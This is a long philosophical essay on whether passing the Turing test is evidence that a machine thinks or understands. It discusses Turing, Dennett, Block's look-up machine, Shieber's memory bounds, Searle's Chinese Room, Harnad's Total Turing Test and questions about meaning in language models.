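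Turing's friend and former student Robin Gandy also gives this reading some support. He said that Turing intended the paper more as propaganda than as a contribution to philosophy, and remembered him reading parts of it aloud with a giggle. But propaganda can contain a serious proposal, and by Gonçalves's own count, Turing called the game a test four times in the paper and an experiment five times. Turing also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his forecasts would come from waiting until the end of the century and "doing the experiment described". Gonçalves takes this as rhetoric, but it reads more naturally as an instruction for checking his prediction. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), which defends the thought-experiment reading, itself cites Mach's remark that thought experiments often prepare the way for physical ones.

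Turing was probably not defining thinking, but he probably did mean a pass to be evidence of it. Oppy and Dowe believe he clearly meant it as probabilistic support, and they point to his forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time. This argument is poor because the 70% is the chance that an interrogator identifies the machine, not the chance that the machine thinks. Turing's comparison with an oral exam is better evidence. Examiners treat a good performance as a reason to believe that the candidate understands, though they know that a well-drilled candidate sometimes passes without understanding.

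### Why a pass might be good evidence

In *An Analysis of the Turing Test* (1976), the philosopher James Moor argued that the game can provide evidence of thinking. On his account, we believe other people think because this belief is part of a theory that explains their actions by certain information processes inside them. He saw no reason why we could not use the same kind of reasoning to come to know that a computer thinks. If a computer passed a rigorous version of the game, we would have good inductive grounds for believing that it thinks, but we would have to reconsider if we found that a human had been running it by remote control. In 2001, Moor was still defending the game as an inductive test rather than an operational definition.

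Proudfoot objects that on this account we learn nothing from the game about intelligence itself, except that it is whatever success indicates. That is true, but Moor can accept it, just as doctors could treat fever as a sign of infection long before they knew about bacteria. A more serious difficulty is that I have further reasons to believe other people think, because they have brains like mine and grew up much as I did. With a machine, I have only the conversation and whatever I know about how its makers built it, and what I know about its makers may count against the conclusion that it thinks.

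In *Can Machines Think?* (1985), the philosopher Daniel Dennett explained why conversation should be such good evidence of thinking. He saw the game as a quick probe, a short test from which you can infer many abilities you haven't tested. He illustrated this with a test for great cities, which a city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, you can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat *quenelles de brochet à la Nantua*, a French dish of pike dumplings, for lunch. Nobody would define greatness by these four things, but a city that can offer them all at short notice almost certainly has universities, good libraries and much else.

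Dennett argued that unrestricted conversation is a probe of this kind. To explain why a joke is funny, for example, a witness needs to know about people, their motives and the subject of the joke. The interrogator can ask about anything, so preparing for a few topics won't help. Dennett concluded that nothing could win the game without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things. He thought Turing had meant the test as a "conversation-stopper", strong enough to satisfy the sternest sceptic.

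Dennett also saw that a city could pass the probe without being great. If the chamber of commerce in Great Falls, Montana, wanted the city on the list, it could hire some musicians, some basketball players and a cook, and rent a cheap Rembrandt. The test therefore works only as long as nobody has much reason to set out to pass it.

### The argument in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing one's confidence in the light of new evidence, makes the dispute easier to follow. In terms of odds it is:

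P(T | E) / P(not-T | E) = P(E | T) / P(E | not-T) × P(T) / P(not-T)

- T is the claim that the machine thinks, and not-T is the claim that it does not.
- E is the result that it passes a stated version of the game, with a fixed length, number of rounds and pass mark.
- P(T) and P(not-T) are the probabilities you gave these two claims before the game. Dividing the one by the other gives the prior odds.
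- P(E | T) is the probability that the machine would pass if it did think, and P(E | not-T) is the probability that it would pass if it did not. Dividing the one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a pass supports T.
- P(T | E) and P(not-T | E) are the probabilities you should give the two claims after the pass, and dividing them gives the new odds.

Suppose you give a machine a 10% chance of thinking, so your prior odds are 1 to 9. You estimate that it would have a 60% chance of passing if it did think, since even a thinking machine might give itself away, and a 2% chance if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.02 = 30. If the machine passes, the odds become 30 to 9, and your confidence that it thinks rises from 10% to about 77%.

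Now keep everything the same except the chance that an unthinking machine passes. All these figures are invented.

| P(E &#124; not-T) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the machine thinks, after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 600 | 98.5% |
| 2% | 30 | 77% |
| 30% | 2 | 18% |
| 60% | 1 | 10% |

In the bottom row the pass is worthless, because an unthinking machine would do just as well as a thinking one.

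The stronger claims for a pass correspond to extreme values of these probabilities. If passing is sufficient for thinking, P(E | not-T) is zero, and a pass settles the question for anyone who thought it open. If passing is also necessary, P(E | T) is 100%. The chauvinism objection amounts to saying that P(E | T) is lower than that, but a lower value weakens the evidence from a pass surprisingly little. In the original example, halving it from 60% to 30% still means that a pass raises the probability that the machine thinks from 10% to about 63%. A fail, on the original figures, lowers that probability only from 10% to about 4%, so the game is much better at supporting the claim that a machine thinks than at refuting it.

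Most of the disagreement is about P(E | not-T), the probability that a machine that doesn't think would pass. Dennett thinks it is tiny if the game is unrestricted and unrigged. People who say a pass shows only that the interrogators couldn't tell the difference think it is large, perhaps as large as P(E | T). The two sides can agree on the formula's other terms and still draw opposite conclusions from the same transcript.

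Some people disagree about the prior odds instead. Anyone certain that only a being with an immortal soul can think has prior odds of zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Turing noticed this, remarking that people who held the theological objection would probably not be interested in any criteria.

### Changing the game changes the odds

A single success can be luck, as the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected in 1994. Oppy and Dowe reply that enough long games against different expert players can make the chance of a lucky pass as small as you like. Suppose an unthinking program has a 30% chance of winning any one game, and it passes if it wins at least half of them. Its chance of passing is 15% over ten games and about 1 in 45,000 over a hundred.

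Playing more games reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't stop a program from passing with a trick that works. Suppose another unthinking program has a trick that wins 60% of its games. Its chance of passing is about 83% over ten games and 98% over a hundred, so repetition makes a misleading result more likely. Experimenters need harder games to detect this program.

Better interrogators can make the game harder. A shrewd examiner follows up vague answers and changes the subject without warning, whereas an average player may just make small talk. Turing wanted average interrogators who were not experts on machines, and Gonçalves suggests that Turing wanted a pass to mark a change in what ordinary people believed. Passing with average interrogators is good evidence of that change but weaker evidence of thinking. The same interrogator can be both a rigorous examiner and a layperson, because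 a barrister or a schoolteacher can be very good at questioning people while knowing nothing about computers. A bored or uncooperative human witness also makes the game easier for the machine.

A longer game also makes a pass stronger evidence of thinking if it lowers an unthinking program's chance of passing proportionally more than a thinking machine's. Both chances may fall, since the program has more time to exhaust its tricks and the thinking machine has more time to reveal that it is not human. Suppose that extending the game from five minutes to an hour cuts P(E | T) from 60% to 30% and P(E | not-T) from 30% to 0.3%. The likelihood ratio then rises from 2 to 100, so a pass in the longer game would raise the probability that the machine thinks from 10% to 92%, even though a thinking machine is half as likely to pass as it was in the shorter one.

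The strength of the evidence also depends on what the machine was built to do. *The flawed Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines that nobody has heard of the game and that an AI built to track rats across a city unexpectedly passes it. This would be very strong evidence of thinking, because it is hard to see why an unthinking rat-tracker should be able to hold a conversation. If its makers had designed it to pass, the same result would be much weaker evidence, just as an exam is a poor measure of students who spent all year studying only the questions on it.

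Gonçalves argues that Turing excluded machines built to pass, and that nobody has therefore ever run a real Turing test. He cites Turing's 1951 warning that it would be "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it grew into a form its teacher had planned. The exclusion would keep the probability that a machine passes without thinking, P(E | not-T), low, but it is hard to find in the 1950 paper. Turing wrote there of preparing a machine for its part in the game, and he described the machine that gets its sums wrong on purpose as "programmed for playing the game". He hoped that a machine would pick up human fallibility through learning, without special coaching, but he did not make this a rule, so an experimenter who wants the stronger evidence has to add it.

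## Could a machine pass without any thinking going on?

The strength of a pass as evidence of thinking depends mostly on how easily an unthinking machine could pass. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that converses as well as any person by looking up every reply in an enormous list. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the idea in a few lines in 1956, but Block worked it out in detail and used it to argue that behaviour alone, however good, is not enough for intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all.

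### A stronger test than Turing's

Block improved the imitation game before attacking it. He thought its human interrogators might reject an intelligent machine because its phrasing sounded mechanical, or be fooled by a mindless one. His example of the second was ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitates a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If you type "My father is afraid of everybody", it may ask what else comes to mind when you think of your father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

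Block therefore dropped the interrogator. He supposed that someone could define a "sensible" reply without mentioning intelligence, though he doubted that anyone could. He then defined intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, as the *capacity* to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Passing by luck is no longer enough, because the machine must also be able to answer questions nobody asked.

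The word "capacity" also avoids several standard objections to behaviourism. A paralysed person can't reply to anything, and a clever person may choose to play dumb, but both still have the capacity. Pretenders seem to be no problem either, because although someone who feels fine can act as if in pain, it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent. Block therefore needed a pretender with no mind to refute the definition.

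### Building the look-up machine

1. Take every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour. There are a great many, but the number is finite, because a typist can produce only so many characters in that time.
2. Keep the strings that read as conversations in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. A huge team of programmers could in principle do this, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
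3. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
4. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It goes on like this until the hour is up.

A simpler version stores the conversations as a tree, with a branch for everything the interrogator might type and only one reply, supplied by the programmers, on each branch. Either machine can answer anything for an hour, and the same method would work for a test of any fixed length. Block nevertheless thought that such a machine "has the intelligence of a toaster".

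His argument runs as follows:

1. If the capacity to reply sensibly to any conversation is sufficient for intelligence, everything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. A look-up machine is logically possible, and it would have that capacity.
3. A look-up machine would not be intelligent.
4. So the capacity is not sufficient for intelligence.
5. An intelligent being and a look-up machine could therefore match in everything they do and everything they would do. Since only one of them is intelligent, intelligence depends partly on how the behaviour is produced.

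Block called the view in the last step psychologism. On this view, some ways of producing replies don't count as intelligent, but a machine doesn't have to work as we do to think. Block said it would be crude chauvinism to deny intelligence to Martians who talked and traded with us merely because their minds worked differently.

People who dislike the argument usually attack its second or third premise. Block defended the third with a story about Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board, so his games are no evidence of his own ability. Similarly, if the look-up machine makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. But Block added in a footnote that a table produced by cosmic accident, with no clever authors, would be just as stupid. So the argument depends on how little the machine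 does between question and answer.

One objection is that the interrogator could defeat the machine by talking for longer than the programmers had planned. Block replied that people have a limit too, since nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years. This is a fair reply to anyone who defines intelligence by behaviour, because saying that people *would* go on for ever if they had endless memory and never got bored is a claim about the mechanisms inside them.

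### How big is the table?

Suppose each of the interrogator's messages has 20 words, with 1,000 choices for each word. That makes 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, possible messages, and the tree needs a reply to each. After each reply the interrogator can again type any of 10⁶⁰ messages, so the second turn needs 10¹²⁰ replies. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if the machine could store a reply on each atom, it would need 10⁴⁰ universes to hold the replies for the second turn.

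Most of those messages are gibberish, so Block discussed a smaller figure. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and Block supposed, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. The smaller figure only delays the problem until the sixth message, when the number of branches reaches 10⁹⁰. The machine also needs replies to gibberish, because the interrogator may type some to see what happens.

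The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a more careful estimate in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). He limited messages to 500 characters and mostly to 10,000 common words, and still counted about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages per turn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his published 2014 figure as about 10²²²⁷⁸ nodes for a conversation of 50 exchanges. The machine would also have to store pauses, because the person it imitates would presumably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

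### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Block didn't think it mattered that his look-up machine was physically impossible, since he was attacking a definition of intelligence. Someone who treats a pass only as evidence of intelligence can grant him this and still ignore the machine, because nothing that actually takes the test could work that way.

Block also suggested that some version of the machine might be physically possible. One idea was to restrict the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. This hardly helps, since the number of possible 20-word strings, 850²⁰, is still about 10⁵⁹. Another idea was that matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, so the tapes could fit inside a head. A third was to combine a few small trees with a set of tricks like ELIZA's. This hybrid would only have to do as well as ordinary people, who get bored and misread things.

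McDermott objected to the bag of tricks. If an interrogator says, "My name is Pradeep. Remember that," a pure look-up machine needs one tree for Pradeep and a separate tree for every other name. A programmer would instead store the name in one place and use a single tree for all of them. But a program with enough such devices to hold a real conversation is no longer a look-up table, and we can't assume that it is as stupid as one. McDermott thought that anyone who claims a few tricks are enough to pass the test should produce the program.

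This is a good answer to Block's hybrid, but it doesn't remove Oppy and Dowe's worry about other ways of faking intelligence, some of which might be small enough to fit in a data centre.

### Shieber's interactive proof

Block's conclusion seems to mean that an interrogator can't tell Aunt Bertha from her table, because the difference between them is on the inside. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) replied that questioning can reveal the difference. He took the idea from interactive proofs, which computer scientists use to check claims they cannot verify directly.

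Suppose I claim that two enormous networks of dots and lines are different, not the same network drawn in two ways. You can't check this yourself, so you secretly pick one, scramble its layout and ask me which it was. If the networks differ and I can tell them apart, I will always answer correctly. If they are the same, I can only guess, and I will be right half the time. If we repeat the test 20 times, my chance of guessing correctly every time is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. With more rounds you can make the chance of error as small as you like, though you never get a proof in the ordinary sense.

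Shieber applied this to conversation in three steps.

First, a sample can reveal a general capacity. Suppose the interrogator tries *k* conversations chosen at random from all possible conversations, and the machine replies sensibly in at least 75% of them. A machine that can handle no more than half of all conversations would do this well with probability less than e^(−*k*/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

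Second, a machine can acquire a general capacity by memorising only if its memory is gigantic. Storing replies to just the conversations in the sample would take little memory, but the interrogator's choices can't be known in advance. To have replies ready for even half of the possible conversations, the machine needs storage that grows exponentially with their length.

Third, no machine can have more storage than the universe. Shieber allowed one bit for every cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, which physicists regard as the smallest region that could hold one, and rounded the total up generously to 10²⁰⁰ bits. English carries about five bits of information per word, because much of what we type is predictable. At 200 words a minute, a normal speaking rate, that comes to about 16.7 bits a second. The longest test that a memorising machine could pass is then roughly

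T = log₂(S) / 16.7 seconds,

where S is its storage in bits. Doubling the storage adds only 0.06 of a second.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, refined the estimate by noting that a stored reply is useless if it is too far away to arrive in time, even at the speed of light. The times below come from his calculations, and the word counts come from the speaking rate he uses.

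| Storage available to the machine | Longest test | Words |
|---|---|---|
| The observable universe, packed as densely as above | 37 seconds | 122 |
| Only what is near enough to reach during the test | 27 seconds | 90 |
| A ball one mile in radius, packed as densely | 23 seconds | 77 |
| The same ball with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds | 19 |

Shieber's post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) gives the limit as "no more than a few seconds", which fits the last row better than the others. The word counts are a better guide than the times because Turing's players type. Someone typing 40 words a minute needs more than two minutes for 90 words, so a machine the size of the solar system might get through a short typed game, but one that engineers could conceivably build would probably fail by the second question.

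Block's idea about infinitely divisible matter doesn't show that the machine could exist either. Shieber pointed out that, according to current work on gravity, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely its matter divides.

The weak point is the random choice of conversations. Real interrogators don't choose at random, and a shrewd one can do better than chance by following up whatever looks suspicious, but many do worse than chance. If interrogators are likely to send only 20 different messages at each of five turns, a tree needs just 20⁵, or 3.2 million, final branches, which would fit on a phone. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) had language models play a similar game against each other, and found that the models asked science, maths and logic questions more often than human interrogators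 do in ordinary Turing tests. Shieber's argument applies to unrestricted questioning, and people who spend five minutes on small talk use little of that freedom.

Shieber conceded that Block is right in principle and that some other argument against the test might succeed. He also described an unthinking program that needs almost no storage. It takes two Turing tests at once and, like Jones at the chessboards, passes each interrogator's messages to the other. Experimenters can prevent this by cutting the machine off from outside contact, but the example illustrates that Shieber's result excludes only machines that have memorised their answers.

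### Might the table think after all?

The remaining reply is that the look-up machine isn't stupid. Oppy and Dowe suggest that it at least processes information, however inefficiently, and that this, together with its excellent behaviour, might be enough for some level of intelligence. That won't persuade anyone who agrees with Block, because a thermostat processes information too, and the dispute is over whether the behaviour should count for anything more.

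McDermott has a better argument, which starts with the table's origin. He agrees that the table doesn't count if actors wrote it by imagining every conversation. An actor who answers live in Aunt Bertha's name is plainly cheating. A team of actors who record answers to every possible next message and play back the right one are also cheating, with a short delay. The recording still has no mind of its own if they work two messages ahead, or three, or the whole hour.

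But suppose scientists had a computer model of Aunt Bertha good enough to converse for an hour. In that time it can pass through only a finite number of states, so an automatic procedure could compute in advance what it would say in every conversation and record the results in a table. Programmers often speed up programs by computing results beforehand, and McDermott regards the table as an optimised form of the same program. He concludes that we should grant the table whatever beliefs and thoughts we would grant the original model. At the least, he thinks, nobody can dismiss the possibility without argument.

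It isn't clear that any thinking would remain after the optimisation. A calculator can print a multiplication table, and the printed sheet contains the right answers but does no multiplication. Perhaps the model of Aunt Bertha does all the thinking while the procedure is running, and the table only stores the results. McDermott has made the third premise less obvious than it looked, but I still think Block is probably right.

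If McDermott were right, Block would lose his clearest example of good conversation without thought, but other examples might replace it. Block himself suggested a computer that works out the path of every particle in your body and so predicts what you would type. It needs no exponential table, so Shieber's limit doesn't touch it. Block called such a machine "arguably" unintelligent, but when he extended the claim to a computer that simulates your psychology, he was on weaker ground, and he later told Shieber that this went too far. The more closely a machine's workings resemble a mind's, the harder it is to be sure that there is no mind. (John Searle's argument that no program understands merely by manipulating symbols would cover all these machines, whatever their size.)

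### Are language models look-up machines?

A large language model is an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to continue it. If it gets through five minutes of varied and unexpected questions, it can't be only repeating what it has read in Block's strict sense of looking up stored replies. A model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits at 16 bits per parameter. By Shieber's formula, a look-up machine of that size would run out of replies after the interrogator had typed about nine words.

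The machine might still rely heavily on memory. In *How much do language models memorize?*, John Morris and colleagues (2025) tried to separate what a model has memorised about particular texts from what it has learnt about language in general. They first trained models on random strings of bits, which contain no patterns, so anything a model learnt about them had to be memorised. The models could hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. On ordinary text, the models memorised until they reached this capacity. With more text, they retained less about each passage and began to generalise.

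The largest of these models had about 1.5 billion parameters. If the same rate held for a model with a trillion parameters, it could memorise 3.6 trillion bits. Ten trillion words of training text contain about 50 trillion bits at Shieber's five bits a word, so the model could memorise about 7% of that text. For the rest, it would have to rely on patterns that apply to many texts.

But 7% of ten trillion words is 700 billion words, and small talk is repetitive. A model could get through much of a chat about the weather from memory. An interrogator who wants evidence of more than memory should ask questions that nobody is likely to have written down, for example by inventing a card game, explaining its rules and asking for a good opening move.

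Generalising isn't the same as thinking either. A straight line fitted to last summer's temperatures and ice-cream sales can predict sales at temperatures that never occurred, but nobody would say that the line thinks. Block said that the look-up machine lacked the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, but admitted that he couldn't say much about what this richness was. A language model does far more processing between question and answer than a look-up table does, so Block's example doesn't apply to it. We need research on how models compute to find out whether this is the right kind of processing for intelligence.

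### Adding an energy limit

Winchell (2025), in *Can machines think efficiently?*, proposes giving the interrogator some information about how each answer is produced, by adding a device to the imitation game that reports how much energy each player uses on each question. The total would include the energy needed to store knowledge, which would be prohibitively high for a look-up machine. Winchell concedes that such a device is impossible in practice and suggests measuring only part of the energy.

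The proposed energy limit can help judge whether a machine's performance justifies the electricity it uses, which is much of what Winchell wants to know, but it is less useful for detecting thought. A pocket calculator adds Turing's two five-digit numbers with far less energy than a person needs, and Winchell uses the same sum to argue for choosing the right tool for a job. An energy limit would exclude a machine that replaces thinking with brute storage, but not one that relies on a simple trick and needs little energy, such as ELIZA.

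## Can conversation alone show that a machine understands?

Block's look-up machine seems stupid because it does so little between question and answer. Some critics of the game think more processing would not help, because a machine could say all the right things without understanding any of them. The neurosurgeon Jefferson made an early version of this objection in his 1949 lecture, *The mind of mechanical man*.

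Jefferson refused to accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and "not only write it but know that it had written it". He thought no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused, although it would be easy to build one that signalled such feelings.

Geoffrey Jefferson asked that a machine feel grief and that it know what a sonnet means. The first requires consciousness and the second requires understanding, and it isn't obvious that a machine must feel anything to understand.

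Turing replied that, taken to its extreme, Jefferson's standard would prevent us from knowing that other people think. If you can be sure that a machine thinks only by being that machine, the same is true of a person. Philosophers call this the problem of other minds. Turing remarked that people avoid arguing about it endlessly by adopting a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He was sure that Jefferson was not a solipsist, someone who holds that you can know only your own mind, and expected him to accept the imitation game instead.

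Turing also imagined an oral exam for the machine that had written the sonnet. The sonnet opens by comparing someone to a summer's day, and the examiner asks whether a spring day would do as well. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Turing doubted that Jefferson could dismiss such answers as "an easy contrivance", which he took to mean something like a recording of a person reading a sonnet.

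This is a good reply about understanding, but it doesn't address the grief and the pleasure, because a witness could explain every word of the poem without having felt anything while writing it.

### Does the oral exam work on a machine?

Jefferson could have rejected both solipsism and the imitation game. The philosopher John Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that we believe dogs and apes have minds partly because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour, and partly because we can see that they are made of much the same stuff as we are. Only the first reason could apply to a machine, so Jefferson could consistently believe in his patients' grief and doubt a computer's.

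Shared biology is a better guide to consciousness than to understanding. If you burn your hand, I have good reason to think it hurts because my nerves are similar to yours. But an examiner can't use shared biology to judge whether you understand Shakespeare, because a candidate who has only memorised the notes has a human brain too. The examiner has to ask questions, and Turing was right that we already rely on them to judge understanding.

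But examiners also rely on what they know about people. They know that human beings can understand poems, so they only have to find out whether this student does. They also know that nobody can memorise very much, so a few unexpected questions will usually expose a student who has only memorised answers. We can't assume either about a machine. A language model has probably trained on thousands of pages about that sonnet, and on Turing's imaginary exam, so the same answers are much weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a schoolchild. Asking about a poem written that morning would be a harder test, because the model could not have trained on it.

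### Searle's Chinese Room

Searle thought harder questions would not help. He was responding to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't include that detail. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story. Searle called this view strong AI and imagined doing the program's work himself.

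1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing.
2. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. He can identify the symbols only by their shapes.
3. They give him a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which symbols to hand back.
4. Unknown to him, the first batch contains background knowledge, the second is a story, and the third is a set of questions about it. The symbols he hands back are answers, and the English rules are the program.
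5. He becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.
6. He also answers questions about stories in English, and does so equally well. He understands the English stories but not a word of the Chinese ones.

Searle drew two conclusions that people often treat as one. The more ambitious is that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives two premises for it. The first is that if strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes anything running it understand Chinese. The second is that Searle could run any such program without understanding Chinese. Together they imply that strong AI is false.

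The other conclusion is that a correct conversation does not prove understanding, because two systems could both pass the Turing test even if only one of them understands. You can accept this and still believe that the right program would understand. For example, the philosopher Georges Rey defends a computational theory of thought but doesn't accept that everything that passes the test thinks.

The claim that a machine could converse without understanding counts only against the view that a pass *guarantees* understanding. The claim that running a program is not enough for understanding would be a much bigger problem, because it could also undermine the weaker view that a pass is evidence of understanding. Searle allowed that a machine might understand because of its physical make-up, as he thought brains do. But if the program fully accounts for the answers, a computer with the right make-up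 and one without it would give the same answers when running the same program. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the conversation would be no evidence about which of them understood.

### The systems reply

Most of Searle's critics agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese. According to the systems reply, he is only one part of a larger system, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system of man, rule book, scratch paper and symbols does understand.

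Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know which Chinese word means "hamburger". Searle also found it hard to see how anyone not "in the grip of an ideology" could think that a man and some bits of paper together understand what the man does not.

But something inside a person can do things that the person can't. Copeland's example is that parts of a cricketer's brain solve the equations needed to catch a ball, although most cricketers could not solve them on paper. The philosopher David Cole suggests asking Searle's Chinese room, in Chinese, how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The answers would not describe Searle. If a mind in the room understands Chinese, it has its own memories and opinions, and we can't learn anything about it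 from the fact that Searle doesn't understand Chinese.

Searle objected that the only reason to believe in this second mind is that it passes the Turing test, when the test's validity is the point in dispute. That's fair, but to prove that no program is enough for understanding, he has to rule out the second mind, and his own failure to notice it doesn't do that. His claim about programs is therefore unproven, though his claim about conversation doesn't depend on the room, since Block's look-up machine is a clearer example.

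Searle's intuition also depends on imagining far too little computation. A language model that uses all of its trillion parameters does roughly two trillion steps of arithmetic to produce each word or piece of a word. A man doing one step a second would need more than 60,000 years to do the same. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but waving it by hand is far too slow to make them visible. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that the room's lack of understanding is obvious, but it doesn't show that the room understands.

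### The robot and other-minds replies

According to the robot reply, a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is, but if it were put in a robot with a camera and arms, it could learn as children do, by seeing and handling hamburgers.

Searle pointed out that anyone who makes this reply already accepts that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and just follows the rules. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that putting a man in the robot's head may be the wrong way to connect symbols to the world, and that its failure wouldn't show that every other way would fail. He admitted, though, that nobody knew what the right way was.

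The other-minds reply is close to Turing's answer to Jefferson. It holds that we know only from their behaviour that other people understand Chinese, so if a computer behaves equally well, we should say that it understands too. Searle answered that the problem was what he attributes to other people when he says that they have mental states, not how he knows that they have them. It couldn't be just running a program, he argued, because a program can run without any understanding.

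This is a sensible distinction, but the second half of the answer works only if the Chinese room has already shown that a program can run without understanding. It also doesn't help anyone who has to judge a machine. Searle thought that Martians made of different stuff might understand, and that whether they did was an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis can work without chlorophyll. We can test for photosynthesis by measuring what a plant produces. If what a speaker produces doesn't count as evidence, it is hard to see what the equivalent test for understanding would be.

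The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined chips replacing your brain cells one by one, each with exactly the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced. You would go on talking just as you do now, but on Searle's view you would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Searle would have to say when that happened and why, though no one could detect the change by listening to you.

### Harnad's Total Turing Test

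Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, thinks that Searle's argument works against programs that only manipulate symbols, and has tried to identify what they lack. In 1990 he compared such a program to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, an example retold in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). Each word is defined only by other Chinese words, so the person never learns what any of them refer to. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Some words must connect to things through the senses and through action, and those words can then be used to explain others. For example, a child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description.

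Harnad therefore wanted a test of everything a person can do with a body as well as everything a person can say. This is the Total Turing Test, or T3. His text-only version, T2, is also demanding. *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, a 2026 post on his blog, describes it as a lifetime of exchanging messages. To pass T3, a machine that talks about hamburgers must also be able to find one in a kitchen, notice that it is burnt and throw it away.

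T3 fixes a weakness in the original game, where an interrogator who has only text can check that a machine's words fit with one another, but not that the machine could apply them to anything. T3 also partly escapes Searle's answer to the robot reply, because the man inside the robot replaces only its computer, while T3 also tests its camera and arms.

The drawback is that T3 brings back the body, which Turing had deliberately excluded, and demands much more than understanding requires. People who are blind or paralysed still understand language. It is more reasonable to treat passing T3 as strong evidence of understanding than as a requirement for it, and nobody knows how much of the body's contribution a machine could do without. Harnad has doubted that anything could pass even a purely verbal test without the abilities that T3 covers. Language models without bodies do well in five-minute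 games, which counts somewhat against his view, but the verbal test he has in mind lasts a lifetime.

T3 doesn't settle whether the machine is conscious either. Harnad argues that a robot whose words were properly connected to the world might still lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding. Like Searle, he ties understanding closely to consciousness, so for him T3 is also an incomplete test of understanding. Anyone who separates the two can accept T3 as a good test of understanding while admitting that it wouldn't show whether a machine feels the grief Jefferson described.

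### Do language models mean what they say?

Schank's programmers had to write down what happens in restaurants, whereas a language model learns such things by predicting text. But a person with enough time could still do the model's arithmetic by hand, so if Searle is right about programs, he is right about language models too. Emma Borg's *LLMs, Turing tests and Chinese rooms* (2025) discusses the prospects for meaning in these models in light of both thought experiments.

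In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a version of the argument to language models. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and begins to answer in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but fails when the other islander asks for help defending against a bear, because it has never encountered the things the words refer to. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning.

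Unlike Searle's man, who never gives a wrong answer, the octopus does, so the story is partly a prediction about language models. That prediction has failed. Current chatbots, trained on vastly more text than two islanders could exchange, can give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller can still say that the advice means nothing to the chatbot, but they can no longer point to its bad answers as the reason.

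One reply is that a word's meaning lies largely in its relations to other words. Few people have perceived a quark or a prime number, and we learn these words mostly from other words. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar point using the logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between reference and sense. "The morning star" and "the evening star" refer to the same planet but present it differently, so they differ in sense. If meaning is only reference, a text-only model's representations are meaningless unless something connects them to the world indirectly, but if meaning also includes sense, those representations may have some meaning.

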